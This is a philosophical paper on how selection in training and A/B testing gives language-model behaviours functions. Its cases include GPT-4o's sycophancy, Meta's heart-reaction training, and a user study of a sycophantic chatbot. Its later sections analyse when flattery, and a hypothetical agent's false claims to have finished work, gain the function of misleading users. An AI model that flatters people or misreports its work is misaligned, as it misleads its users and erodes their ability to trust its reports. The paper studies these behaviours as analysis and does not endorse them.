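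The test explains why HH, a model disposed to flatter, was deployed in a product that 500 million people used each week, by the company's count in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If the test users had disliked HH, it would probably have gone unused, but it would still have had the same disposition. And if training had produced only candidates that didn't flatter, the test could not have led to the release of one that did.

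Training and testing favoured different things in this case, although both responded to users' approval. The new reward signal favoured *replies* of the kind that had earned a thumbs-up, while the test favoured a *version* whose users, among other things, came back the next day. Some habits will do well by one standard and badly by the other, such as a charming farewell that earns a thumbs-up but ends the conversation. Training could therefore have given the flattery the function of winning approval, and the test could have given it the function of bringing users back.

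The rollback was also a selection among versions, though a messier one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. GG was sycophantic too. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it had made gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. GG's flattery therefore returned to hundreds of millions of users as a by-product, just as the green balls in Sober's toy reach the bottom because they are small. Within a few days, OpenAI had probably selected one version *for* its flattery, or for something the flattery did, and another in spite of it.

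OpenAI has since changed what it selects for. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. These figures came from a random sample of the model's replies, not from anything users did. If a company releases a version because of such a figure, users' approval plays no part in the decision, so the model's lower sycophancy does not gain the function of pleasing them.

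### Meta's test of heart reactions

GPT-4o's candidates differed in many ways at once. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a more controlled comparison at Meta. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, or "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of the Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction received. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Users of the Meta AI chatbot got one of the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

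| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Hearts are rare, at about one for every thousand replies, so a gain of 28 per cent means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95 per cent interval for that gain runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million. For the moderate version it runs from 7 to 187, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send dozens. The aggressive version's gain is large enough that a wider, corrected interval would still exclude zero, but the moderate version's might not be.

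The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Reply length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and they tended to bring conversations to a close. In one example, the model answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person who was typing gibberish.

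The researchers trace the goodbyes to the data. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made goodbyes more common. But the goodbyes can't explain many of the extra hearts. Their share of replies rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, or about 20,800 more goodbyes per million replies. If each was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they account for about 21 of the roughly 280 extra hearts per million replies. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and the tone is the obvious candidate.

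The trial therefore separates two dispositions that appeared together, the cheerfulness and the goodbyes. If Meta had released the aggressive version because of the hearts it received, there would be a good case that the cheerfulness had the function of winning hearts, and a very weak case that the goodbyes did. But the paper does not report which of the three versions Meta kept, and until somebody acts on the result, a trial only measures the versions and does not give their dispositions functions.

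The paper does propose acting on such results by using the reward model's score to block any version likely to earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The researchers had the model score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions, none of them trained for hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate found in live A/B tests. The forecasts were less accurate for the versions trained to score well. Predicted hearts rose by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, against real gains of 9.7 and 28 per cent.

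### Thousands of dispositions in one version

HH's win, like any choice between whole versions, does not show which traits made the difference. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) acknowledges this limit in reporting a test of a new system for running digital avatars on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service. The test covered 1,976,770 visitors, and the new system increased views of product pages. But the two groups used complete systems that differed in several respects, so the gain could be credited only to the new system as a whole, not to the model, the software around it or the routing of requests individually.

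More visitors would not have helped. A test with two million people can measure the difference between two bundles very precisely, but it still compares only two bundles.

Organisms are also bundles of traits, but selection among them can still show what a single trait contributes. A zebra survives or dies with its stripes, teeth and temper together, yet biologists still say that selection favoured the stripes. There are many zebras, and breeding reshuffles their traits. Over generations, some striped zebras will have bad teeth and some plain ones will have good teeth, so the contribution of the stripes can show up separately. An A/B test of two versions is more like a comparison of two zebras, however many users take part.

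I think the natural reading of this objection, that a win is never *for* any one disposition, claims too much.

Flattery may have caused the test users to come back even if nobody can establish that it did. Several dispositions can also have contributed, with better code bringing back some people and compliments bringing back others. But the objection does show that we can't infer a disposition's function from the test result alone, since HH also won with its knowledge of chess, which very likely made no difference.

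A company can get better evidence. Meta varied one setting in training, although even that changed the tone, the questions and the goodbyes together. A company could also serve the same weights with and without a system-prompt instruction not to flatter, the route OpenAI used for its Sunday-night repair of HH. The instruction would have to be effective, and OpenAI says that system prompts influence a model's replies less than post-training does.

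Users sometimes say which disposition they value in a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Its admirers had already saved it from removal once, and they objected again, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. If OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until then because people missed its warmth, the warmth helps to explain why the model lasted. On Garson's theory, this could give the warmth a function even if keeping the model produced no new copies of it. People can be wrong about what they like, but their accounts at least distinguish a model's warmth from its coding ability.

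Derived functions can avoid the problem for single replies. If OpenAI released HH because its replies pleased people, then HH is a device with the function of pleasing people by writing replies, and each reply it then wrote had the derived function of pleasing its reader. A woman who showed HH her short story that weekend got a comment with that function, whichever of HH's dispositions had made it win the test. This doesn't settle what the gushing in the comment was for, because a sober comment from HH would have had the same derived function.

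### One bit per update

An A/B test also passes on very little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When a company tests an update and then releases or drops it, the decision carries at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. If nine updates in ten pass, the average is about 0.47 bits. Choosing the best of eight candidates carries up to three bits. Five yes-or-no decisions, one for each of GPT-4o's major updates, could together pick out only one possibility from 32. Training, by contrast, scores enormous numbers of replies and adjusts billions of weights in response.

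A/B tests alone are therefore very unlikely to have produced any elaborate behaviour, such as a subtle way of keeping people talking, because they involve only a handful of release decisions.

A process can give a trait a function without having built the trait. Griffiths requires only that selection help explain why a trait is present at all, and Garson follows him. One decision gave ChatGPT's users HH's flattery instead of what a rival candidate would have written, and the size of that effect doesn't depend on how many bits of information the decision contained. On Bourrat's scale of stronger and weaker functions, a function from a single A/B test is real but weak. It could grow stronger at a company like Meta, which tests every update and builds on the results.

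The count also leaves out what engineers learn from a test's numbers, beyond which version won. They can use these numbers to decide what to try next. If they see that a warmer version did better by 3 per cent, they may make the next one warmer still. Engineers get much more than one bit of information this way, but its effect on later versions depends on their expectations, which raises the question of whether the result is selection or design.

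### Designed functions and selected functions

People at OpenAI chose HH on purpose. One might say that tools get their functions from the people who make and choose them, so any function HH's habits have is designed, and the analogy with zebras is irrelevant.

Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, examines the French philosopher's argument, made in 1899 and 1900, that a thing's function is the advantage for which it was selected over other possibilities. Natural selection tries the possibilities out, while an intelligent designer compares them in thought, so that "the trials are made ideally instead of being carried out". Goblot counted both as selection and held that both give functions of the same kind.

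Garson thinks this relies on an ambiguity. His counterexample is the first twist corkscrew, which the Reverend Samuel Henshall invented in 1795. From the start, its function was to open wine bottles, although no corkscrew of that type had ever opened one. Henshall made it because he *expected* it to open bottles, but an expected advantage is not a real one. For a selected function, things of that type must actually have had the effect in the past, while a designed function requires only the right relation to somebody's mind. Garson doubts that any single theory will cover both. Design also doesn't require ideas to compete in the designer's head, since a god who simply knew what to make would still have made things with functions.

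By this standard, whether OpenAI chose deliberately matters less than whether it chose because of real effects or expected ones. An engineer who makes a model warmer because she expects people to like it immediately gives the warmth a designed function. If the company then runs an A/B test, carrying out the trials that Goblot's designer only imagines, and releases the model because users did like it, the warmth also has a history of being selected for its real effects.

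Garson allows for this in his later work. He mentions "artifact selection" and some forms of sexual selection as processes that involve minds and can still produce selected functions. Peahens' preferences helped give peacocks their tails, and OpenAI's staff played a similar part when they looked at the results and chose HH.

A version can therefore have both a selected function and a designed function, and the two may differ. OpenAI says that it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. If HH's warmth also won its test by bringing people back, a reply that flattered someone into returning without helping them would perform the selected function but not the designed one. Some philosophers would say that even the designed function depends less on the company's intentions. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that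 the usual view, that an artefact's function depends on its maker's intentions, is fatally flawed.

The two kinds are harder to tell apart when a forecast replaces the test. Live tests use up traffic and take days, and companies can run only so many. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* therefore presents a classifier that predicts how an A/B test will turn out. When it was frozen and checked against later tests, it beat the best of five existing evaluators by 25.7 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms. Meta's proposed gate would work similarly.

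A version that a company releases on a forecast alone is like Henshall's corkscrew, since it has not yet pleased anybody. Its habits may still have a history of pleasing users, if it inherited them from earlier versions and the forecasting model learned to favour them because users had responded well. Meta's reward model was trained on hearts that users gave to replies, and many of those hearts went to a warm goodbye at the end of a conversation. A goodbye at that point therefore has a history of being liked, while a goodbye to someone who has just said hello is supported only by the reward model's mistaken prediction that users would like it.

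## Deciding which selection is the most recent, and whether it replaces training

A habit that survives both training and an A/B test has been selected twice, possibly for a different effect each time. The simplest way to choose between the two selections is to count only training, because training changes a model's weights and everything the model can do depends on them. Philosophers who apply selected-effects theories to language models have mostly looked for functions in training.

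### The case for training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether anything inside a language model is about the world or only about words. According to the theories they use, a pattern of activity inside a model represents a fact only if it carries information about that fact and has the function of carrying that information. They trace this function to training.

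Their clearest case is fine-tuning on human preferences. Suppose the people judging the replies always prefer the more truthful one. Patterns of activity that carry information about the world help the model write true replies, so training preserves them. Carrying that information becomes their function, and remains so even when the model gets something wrong.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure and isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a procedure can give a model functions without adding much to its abilities. That seems right, but it also helps the case for selection during deployment. By the same reasoning, an A/B test isn't ruled out as a source of functions just because it adds nothing to a model's abilities.

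They also imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would behave identically, but they hold that its internal states would have no functions because nothing had selected them. If a model that had only been pre-trained ended up with those weights by luck, it would have only the functions that pre-training can give. So two models with the same weights can differ in their functions. This undermines the simplest argument that functions come from training and not deployment, which is that deployment can't affect functions because it doesn't change the weights.

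A new use is not enough, though. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks spoken instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent. In a later post about their paper, they require that a state was selected because the information it carried helped the system persist or reproduce. An A/B test does more than give a model a new use, and a version that stays in service because it beat a rival could meet that condition.

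*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) makes a similar distinction with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy because, after children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer hasn't reworked the basic product for that purpose, so lubricating is not its function. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers first train them to predict text and then train them further to answer questions and give advice.

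An A/B test seems to fall between these cases, because the company doesn't alter the winning version. Its choice may still help give that version a function, as with WD-40, which is named after its fortieth formula. If the makers chose that formula because it displaced water better than the others, their choice is part of why displacing water is its function, even if they never altered it afterwards.

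Grzankowski and colleagues also point out a mathematical parallel between learning and evolution. In a simple model of learning, each success adds to a response's weight, which makes that response more likely next time. The same model describes natural selection if the weights stand for shares of a population. The weights could also stand for shares of a chatbot's users, if a company keeps moving people towards whichever version retains them best.

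### What "recent" means for a model

If both training and later tests can give outputs functions, modern-history theories base those functions on whichever selection is recent. Griffiths counts selection as recent if it falls within the time in which enough variants would have appeared for an unused trait to decay, as the eyes of cave fish have.

For a language model, the variants have to be changes that later versions inherit, such as changes to the weights or the system prompt. Variation among a frozen model's replies can't cause a habit to decay, because selecting among them doesn't change the model.

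Griffiths's period runs back from today until there has been enough variation for an unused habit to decay. A fixed snapshot, a version that a company keeps available without changing it, hasn't varied since its training ended, so the period reaches back into its training. That training therefore stays recent for as long as the snapshot lasts, even if that is ten years.

The period might not include all of the training, because a habit from pre-training could have had time to decay during fine-tuning. But preference training usually discourages large changes from the model's earlier behaviour, which slows the decay of unrewarded habits.

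A product with weekly updates is different because its versions form a lineage. Suppose each update weakens an unrewarded habit by a tenth because the developers are training for other things. After seven updates, the habit has 48 per cent of its original strength. If losing half counts as significant decay, the period is seven updates. That is less than two months for this product, but twenty-one months for one with quarterly updates. The figure of a tenth is invented, but a company could measure the real one by ceasing to reward a habit and tracking how quickly it fades.

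The same weights can belong to both a snapshot and a product. Suppose the company skips its updates for six months. Griffiths allows for selection that *would* have acted if variants had appeared at the expected rate. The product's expected rate is one update a week, so all six months count and its training may no longer be recent. The snapshot's expected rate is zero, so its training is still as recent as it was before the six months. Anyone who says that a model's training is no longer recent therefore has to specify whether they mean the snapshot or the product.

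### Usefulness without recent selection

Schwartz argues that a trait can have a function even when no recent selection has favoured it for performing that function. The trait may not have varied, for example, so selection had nothing to act on. Selection can itself reduce variation by favouring genes that produce an important trait reliably, whatever mutations occur elsewhere in the genome. In one experiment, researchers inserted DNA at random into the genomes of fruit flies, and the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least.

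Variants may also have appeared but died out for an unrelated reason. Suppose a mutation gives some birds feathers that are worse for both flying and keeping warm. If these birds die of cold before they ever fly, the better feathers stay common, but not because they help with flight.

Schwartz also gives a real example, the mouse gene *Syk*. Researchers bred mice without it to confirm its role in the development of certain immune cells. Most of the mice died before birth or soon after, apparently because the gene also matters for blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain the gene because of what it does in the embryo, regardless of its role in immunity.

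Biologists rarely have the data to rule out such possibilities. Schwartz says that on a modern-history theory, they could almost never be confident that a heart is for pumping blood. He thinks they can often be surer about the distant past. For example, tiny hooks hold a feather together as a smooth surface for flight, and they would be very hard to explain if selection had never favoured flying. Godfrey-Smith accepts the risk that many claims about functions are false, and Griffiths leaves it to biologists to find out how often the problem arises. Schwartz replies that an account of a concept biologists already use shouldn't make that concept depend on assumptions they can't check.

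With a frozen model, we can be certain there is no variation. Suppose a snapshot has translated accurately for two years without competing against another version. If "recent" means the past year, Godfrey-Smith's definition implies that accuracy stopped being a function of the model's translating even though neither the model nor its use had changed, which is hard to believe. Griffiths avoids this result only because his period extends back to the model's training.

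Models that do change can have the problem that *Syk* illustrates. An update that makes translations worse may also make the model write broken code, and so fail a coding check before anyone tests its translations. The company then rejects the update because of the code, which also keeps the product's translations accurate.

Schwartz's own theory, the continuing-usefulness theory, separates selection from usefulness. A trait has the function of doing F if it meets two conditions:

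1. At some time, perhaps long ago, natural selection produced, modified or maintained the trait because doing F helped its bearers to survive and reproduce.
2. Doing F has recently made an important contribution to the survival and reproduction of organisms with the trait.

The second condition doesn't require rivals or variants. Naked mole rats' eyes fail it because they no longer let the animals see. The frozen translator can meet both conditions. Training favoured accuracy, and accuracy still helps keep the model in service if customers pay for the model partly for its accuracy.

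The second condition requires a trait to help keep the model in use, which is different from being useful to customers. If a company runs a translator only to collect data, and would run it even if the translations were poor, their accuracy fails this condition however much it helps people. A habit that happens to bring customers back fails the first condition, and is a lucky accident on this theory, if neither training nor any test ever favoured it for doing so.

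### One habit with two histories

Suppose a model tends to begin its comments on short stories by naming a strength, such as quick dialogue. In training, judges favoured these openings because they were accurate. After release, the company updates the model every week for a year and uses A/B tests to decide which versions to keep. Versions with these openings keep winning because writers feel flattered and come back. Suppose for now that accuracy has no effect on whether writers return, so the openings are no longer rewarded for it.

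Both histories concern the same habit. This matters because, if training had favoured accurate replies and the tests had favoured another kind, accurate replies could keep their function while becoming rarer, as Griffiths's Doves do when Hawks spread.

Suppose instead that the company runs a single A/B test soon after training, chooses a version with these openings because they flatter people, and then leaves it unchanged for a year. The table gives the function of the openings at the end of the year in each case.

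| Theory | Weekly updates for a year | One test, then frozen for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Selection at any time | Informing and flattering | Informing and flattering |
| Modern history, with "recent" meaning the past few months | Flattering | Neither |
| Griffiths's version of modern history | Flattering | Informing and flattering |
| Continuing usefulness | Flattering, plus informing if that still helps to keep the model in service | Flattering, plus informing if that still helps to keep the model in service |
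| Generalized selected effects | Informing and flattering | Informing and flattering |

The generalized theory gives both functions because Garson's definition, like Millikan's and Neander's, sets no date for the selection.

Where the table lists only flattering, the openings gained that function from the tests, but the tests are not why they lost the function of informing. On a modern-history theory, they lost it because they went too long without selection for accuracy, and they would have lost it even if no test had ever favoured flattery.

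They also happen at different speeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give functions to the model with the lucky random weights. So a function can begin with a single round of selection, but on Griffiths's measure it lapses only after a whole period. With the invented figure of a tenth, the openings would have both functions for most of the first two months. A product that changes often will probably have such overlaps much of the time.

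The accuracy might also survive because it makes the praise more flattering. Perhaps a writer enjoys hearing that her dialogue is quick only if it is. If accurate praise brought back more writers than empty praise, then the tests selected for accuracy too, and informing would belong in every row where flattering appears. The company could check this by testing a version that praises strengths chosen at random. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's proximate function of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from ultimate functions, such as describing the world correctly, that it performs by doing so.

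None of these theories ranks a habit's functions. If the openings have the functions of informing and flattering, then one that praises clumsy dialogue as quick flatters but fails to inform. Recent selection can outrank training only in the sense that some theories stop counting training as a source of the habit's functions.

After a year of updates, it may be unclear whether the habit is still the same. Schwartz admits that evolution alone doesn't settle how to divide an animal into parts, so biologists may disagree about whether an old structure changed or a new one appeared beside it. Similarly, if the openings drifted from naming strengths to paying compliments, one person could say the old habit gained a function and another that a new one replaced it.

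Different parts of a system can also have different histories. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many AI systems now combine language models with memory and other tools, and suggest that the components may get their content in different ways. Training could fix the function of a pattern of activity inside the generator while a test fixes the function of the version that contains it, in which case the two don't conflict.

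### When records of use become training data

Companies also train new versions on records of how people used earlier ones, as Meta did with its chat characters. A thumbs-up given in March then comes after one version is trained and before the next one is. "After training" is therefore clear for a single version but means little for the product as a whole. Griffiths's measure can still be applied to the product because it counts updates, whether the selection between them happened in training or in a test.

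Stored records let selection happen long after the effects it is based on, which seldom happens in biology. When feathers keep a bird alive through the winter, the useful effect and the selection happen at about the same time. But a company can train a model in 2026 on ratings from 2023, and a style that pleased people then may annoy them now.

Modern-history theories, as Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith state them, use the date of the selection, so that style would still have the function of delighting people. But these theories require recent selection in order to exclude uses that have ended. For models that learn from old records, using the date of the effects would make more sense. The continuing-usefulness theory already gives the right result, because a style that now annoys people no longer helps keep the model in service by delighting them.

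Something like selection might occur while a model is writing. If a prompt lists several colour names with their numerical coordinates, a model can often supply the coordinates for another colour without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that in such cases the model's processing selects patterns of activity that suit the task, which would make this the most recent selection.

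But the patterns haven't yet had any effects outside the model that could explain why they won, so they fail the requirement that an effect come before the sorting. They seem better described as having derived functions. If training favoured the model because it adapted to examples, a new pattern can get its function from that ability, much as a new pattern on a chameleon's skin gets its function from the chameleon's ability to change colour.

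### Doing without history

These questions about dates would not matter if functions didn't depend on history. In the internet forum conversation *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a participant named Ramana considers a heart that came into existence by chance but still pumps. Ramana thinks that denying it a function because it didn't evolve misses the reason for caring about functions.

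Goal-contribution accounts also define function without reference to history. On these accounts, a thing's function is roughly what it regularly contributes to a goal, such as an organism's survival. The philosophers Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini have defended such an account. On this view, flattery could gain a function as soon as it regularly served a goal and lose that function when it no longer did. But a chatbot has no obvious goal of its own comparable to an animal's survival, so someone has to decide whose goals count.

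A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* ("etiological" functions are those that depend on history), proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. By this definition, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded it for predicting text.

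The parts of a system get their functions by contributing to what the whole is for. This is meant to answer the objection that engineers don't understand a neural network's inner workings well enough to intend anything for its parts. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming the plates was a function of the minerals.

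Flattery could get a function in the same way. If a company runs a chatbot to keep subscribers, and flattery keeps them, then keeping subscribers is a function of the flattery, even if nobody at the company has noticed. But the flattery is a fault if the company runs the chatbot only to give sound advice and flattery interferes with that.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that deployment functions suit research on the inner workings of models, because researchers mostly want to know how a model's parts help or hinder the tasks people use it for now. That is a good reason to use them in that research. But they don't explain why a chatbot flatters people, and a habit could have a deployment function without any selection.

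The account also conflicts with the verdict on WD-40, because people use it as a lubricant and lubricating would therefore be one of its deployment functions. Leaving out history doesn't remove conflicts between functions either. A writer may use a chatbot to get honest criticism while the company runs it to keep her subscription, so a false compliment can serve the company's purpose and defeat hers. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the best theory of representation for artificial neural networks may differ substantially from those developed for animals.

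### What training selects for

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection but argues that it favours models that produce suitable language. A frog that mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so its survival depends on its contact with the world. When a language model makes a mistake, a human rater compares its words with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. According to Cojocariu, the model's only connection to the world is through the raters.

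He illustrates this with settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. The settlers' language soon adapts to life there, where "outside" means a deadly vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers wrote.

If Cojocariu is right, training would have favoured the openings because they seemed accurate to judges, and the tests would have favoured them because they pleased writers. Both selections would then have depended on readers' reactions, so they would differ much less than the story of the openings suggested.

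But selection by a judge can still be selection for a real effect. A shepherd breeds from the dogs she thinks work best, yet the dogs' function is to herd sheep, because she bases her opinion on how well they herd. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues similarly that fine-tuning on human feedback can select against a false answer because it is false.

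The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people have heard the news. A model without further training still gives the capital as Warsaw. That answer remains a good prediction of what people write, but it is no longer true. Raters who hadn't heard the news would also approve of it, which partly supports Cojocariu. Training can favour true answers over false ones only when the raters, or another source of scores, can distinguish them.

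The objection is weaker against functions that come from deployment. Flattery affects the person who reads it, and in an A/B test that person's behaviour helps decide which version survives, so no rater has to stand in for her. Facts can also affect the outcome more directly than through a rater's beliefs, as when a baker abandons a chatbot because its advice ruined her bread. If the settlers on Mars had several versions and kept only those whose advice was safe to follow, they could end up with better advice before anyone trained a model on their writing.

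## Deciding whether a selected function is to mislead

Most people who use a chatbot get only faint signs that a reply was wrong, and sometimes they get none. If they keep a reply because they believe something false in it, selection may be favouring such replies because they mislead people.

### Deception without intention

Female *Photuris* fireflies deceive male *Photinus* fireflies by imitating the flashes of *Photinus* females, and they eat the males that respond. The *Photuris* females surely have no intentions about what the males believe, so they don't fit the usual definition of deceiving, which is intentionally causing someone to believe something that one believes to be false.

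Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, therefore replace the intention with a function. On their definition, a state, such as a flash, a colour pattern or an utterance, is deceptive if and only if:

1. It has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping them from learning something.
2. It does misinform them.

The function can come from natural selection, as with the fireflies, or from a speaker's intention. Either way, the definition requires more than a false belief. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see predators. A monkey that calls because it mistook something for a predator misinforms the others, but alarm calls exist because they were right often enough, so the mistaken call is an error.

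Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, likewise holds that behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. He distinguishes two ways of misleading people without deceiving them, by mistake and by accident, using an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he thinks it is his own has made a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey but it moves as he fires and he hits his neighbour's, that is an accident. A chatbot that repeats a wrong date it learned from its training text makes something like a mistake. If it usually gives the right date but gives a wrong one because it randomly picked an unlikely word, that is something like an accident. Neither reply is deceptive on a functional definition, even if people believe it.

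Artiga and Paternotte's first definition leaves open what it is to be misinformed. One candidate is a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which compares the probability of a fact before and after a signal:

log₂(P(fact given the signal) / P(fact)).

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her booking has failed, and it has. A chatbot then tells her that the booking succeeded, and she lowers her estimate to 1 per cent. The measure is log₂(0.01/0.1), or about −3.3 bits, which is negative because the reply moved her away from the truth. Vague truths can also count as misinformation. If her train leaves at 7.10, a reply that it leaves at 7.10 or 7.40 makes the wrong time, 7.40, look more likely.

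Partly because of such cases, Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, narrowed the definition so that a deceptive state has the function of causing a *false representation* by partly copying something else. The firefly copies another firefly's flash, and a liar copies what an honest speaker would say. A deceiver can copy something that doesn't exist. Some orchids resemble a whole group of pea plants rather than any one species, and a liar can use a sentence that nobody has ever said. A chatbot's false report can therefore be deceptive even if its wording is new, because it resembles the report that an honest system would give after doing the work.

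A reply that hides the truth, for example by leaving out a medicine's side effect, is deceptive only if its function is to create or maintain a false belief, such as the belief that the medicine has no side effects.

### Whether misleading people explains the selection

A reply, or a kind of reply, has the function of misleading people only if selection favoured it *because* it misled them. It isn't enough for the reply to be false, or even for selection to favour false replies. Two cases with invented numbers show the difference.

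In the first case, people ask a chatbot about a strange noise in their car. It writes 1,000 replies, half of them reassuring. Suppose 30 per cent of the reassuring replies are false, and 10 per cent of the others. Users keep 80 per cent of the reassuring replies and 50 per cent of the others. Because they all like the kind tone, they keep true and false reassuring replies at the same rate, even when they already know the facts.

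| | Written | Kept | False among those written | False among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring replies | 500 | 400 | 150 | 120 |
| Other replies | 500 | 250 | 50 | 25 |
| All replies | 1,000 | 650 | 200 (20%) | 145 (22%) |

Falsehood has become slightly more common, but only because reassuring replies are more often false. Users would have been just as likely to keep a false reassurance if it had been true. In Sober's terms, there is selection *for* reassurance and only selection *of* falsehood.

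The second case concerns an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. It sometimes reports that it has finished a piece of work when it hasn't. Users keep such a report 90 per cent of the time when they believe it and 20 per cent of the time when they detect the falsehood. Suppose that they keep an honest admission of failure 40 per cent of the time. If they detect a share d of the false reports, the share they keep is

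0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × d = 0.9 − 0.7d.

When users detect one in ten false reports, they keep 83 per cent of all false reports, about twice the rate for honest admissions. When they detect every false report, they keep only 20 per cent, half the rate for honest admissions. Users therefore keep false reports more often than honest admissions only because the false reports mislead them, and this difference disappears once they detect about 71 per cent of the false reports. If the company then keeps the version whose reports users kept, or trains the next version on those reports, the habit of making false reports can acquire the function of misleading people.

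Real figures like these would need careful handling, because the users who detect false reports may be more demanding and keep less of everything. To test this, the company could show a random half of its users whether the work had passed its checks. If false reports lost their advantage in that half, the advantage must have come from users believing them.

The first case gets harder if reassurance comforts only the people who believe it, because it then matters which version the reassuring one competed with. If the other version never reassures anyone, the reassuring version gains from true reassurances as well as false ones, so comforting people explains its success better than misleading them does. If the other version reassures people only when the facts allow it, both versions give the true reassurances, and the reassuring version's whole advantage comes from people who believe false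 ones. So if it wins, its indiscriminate reassurance could acquire the function of misleading them.

Best-of-n sampling picks a reply before anyone reads it, so the reply can't be picked because it misled its own reader. But the reward model may have been trained on the judgments of people whom earlier replies misled.

Users may also learn to check the agent's work. Artiga and Paternotte consider the objection that deception never lasts long enough to acquire a function, because victims keep evolving defences and deceivers keep evolving ways around them. They answer that a trait can be an adaptation without lasting long or spreading through the whole population, and they adopt Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, on which functions depend only on recent selection. On that theory, the agent's false reports could have the function of misleading people now and lose it some time after most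 users had learned to check the work.

### Flattery and long conversations

When a chatbot praises a writer's short story, she may come back because she now thinks the story is better than it is. Or she may simply enjoy compliments without believing them. Only the first explanation supports the claim that the praise has the function of misleading her. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because test users liked it, but their approval doesn't show that the update had given them false beliefs.

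A company could investigate by telling a random half of its writers that the chatbot praises nearly every story. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explains why such knowledge matters, using an imaginary species of firefly. When one of these fireflies enters a new area, it has a 1/3 chance of finding a mate, a 1/6 chance of finding a predator and a 1/2 chance of finding nothing. At first only mates flash. Then predators begin to copy the flash, and the fireflies eventually learn that a flash means a 2/3 chance of a mate and a 1/3 chance of a predator. A predator's flash now raises a firefly's estimate of the chance of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, so by one measure it no longer misleads the firefly.

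A reader of the post objected that the firefly approaches because the flash still makes a mate seem more likely. Praise can work the same way. A writer who knows that the chatbot praises every good story and half of the weak ones can allow for this and still end up too hopeful about a weak story. But if she knows it praises every story, she learns nothing about her own from the praise, so she must have some other reason if she keeps coming back.

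A chatbot can mislead users by agreeing with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two prediction programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a more sycophantic chatbot on one program and a less sycophantic one on the other. When a student's question contained a misconception, the more sycophantic chatbot tended to endorse it, while the other tended to correct it.

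Students achieved on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement in their program's score with the less sycophantic chatbot, and 5 per cent with the more sycophantic one. Results varied widely, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). In a quiz about the task, students were also less confident in correct beliefs, or more confident in wrong ones, after using the more sycophantic chatbot. Yet 71 per cent noticed no difference between the two, and students rated them about equally helpful and reliable.

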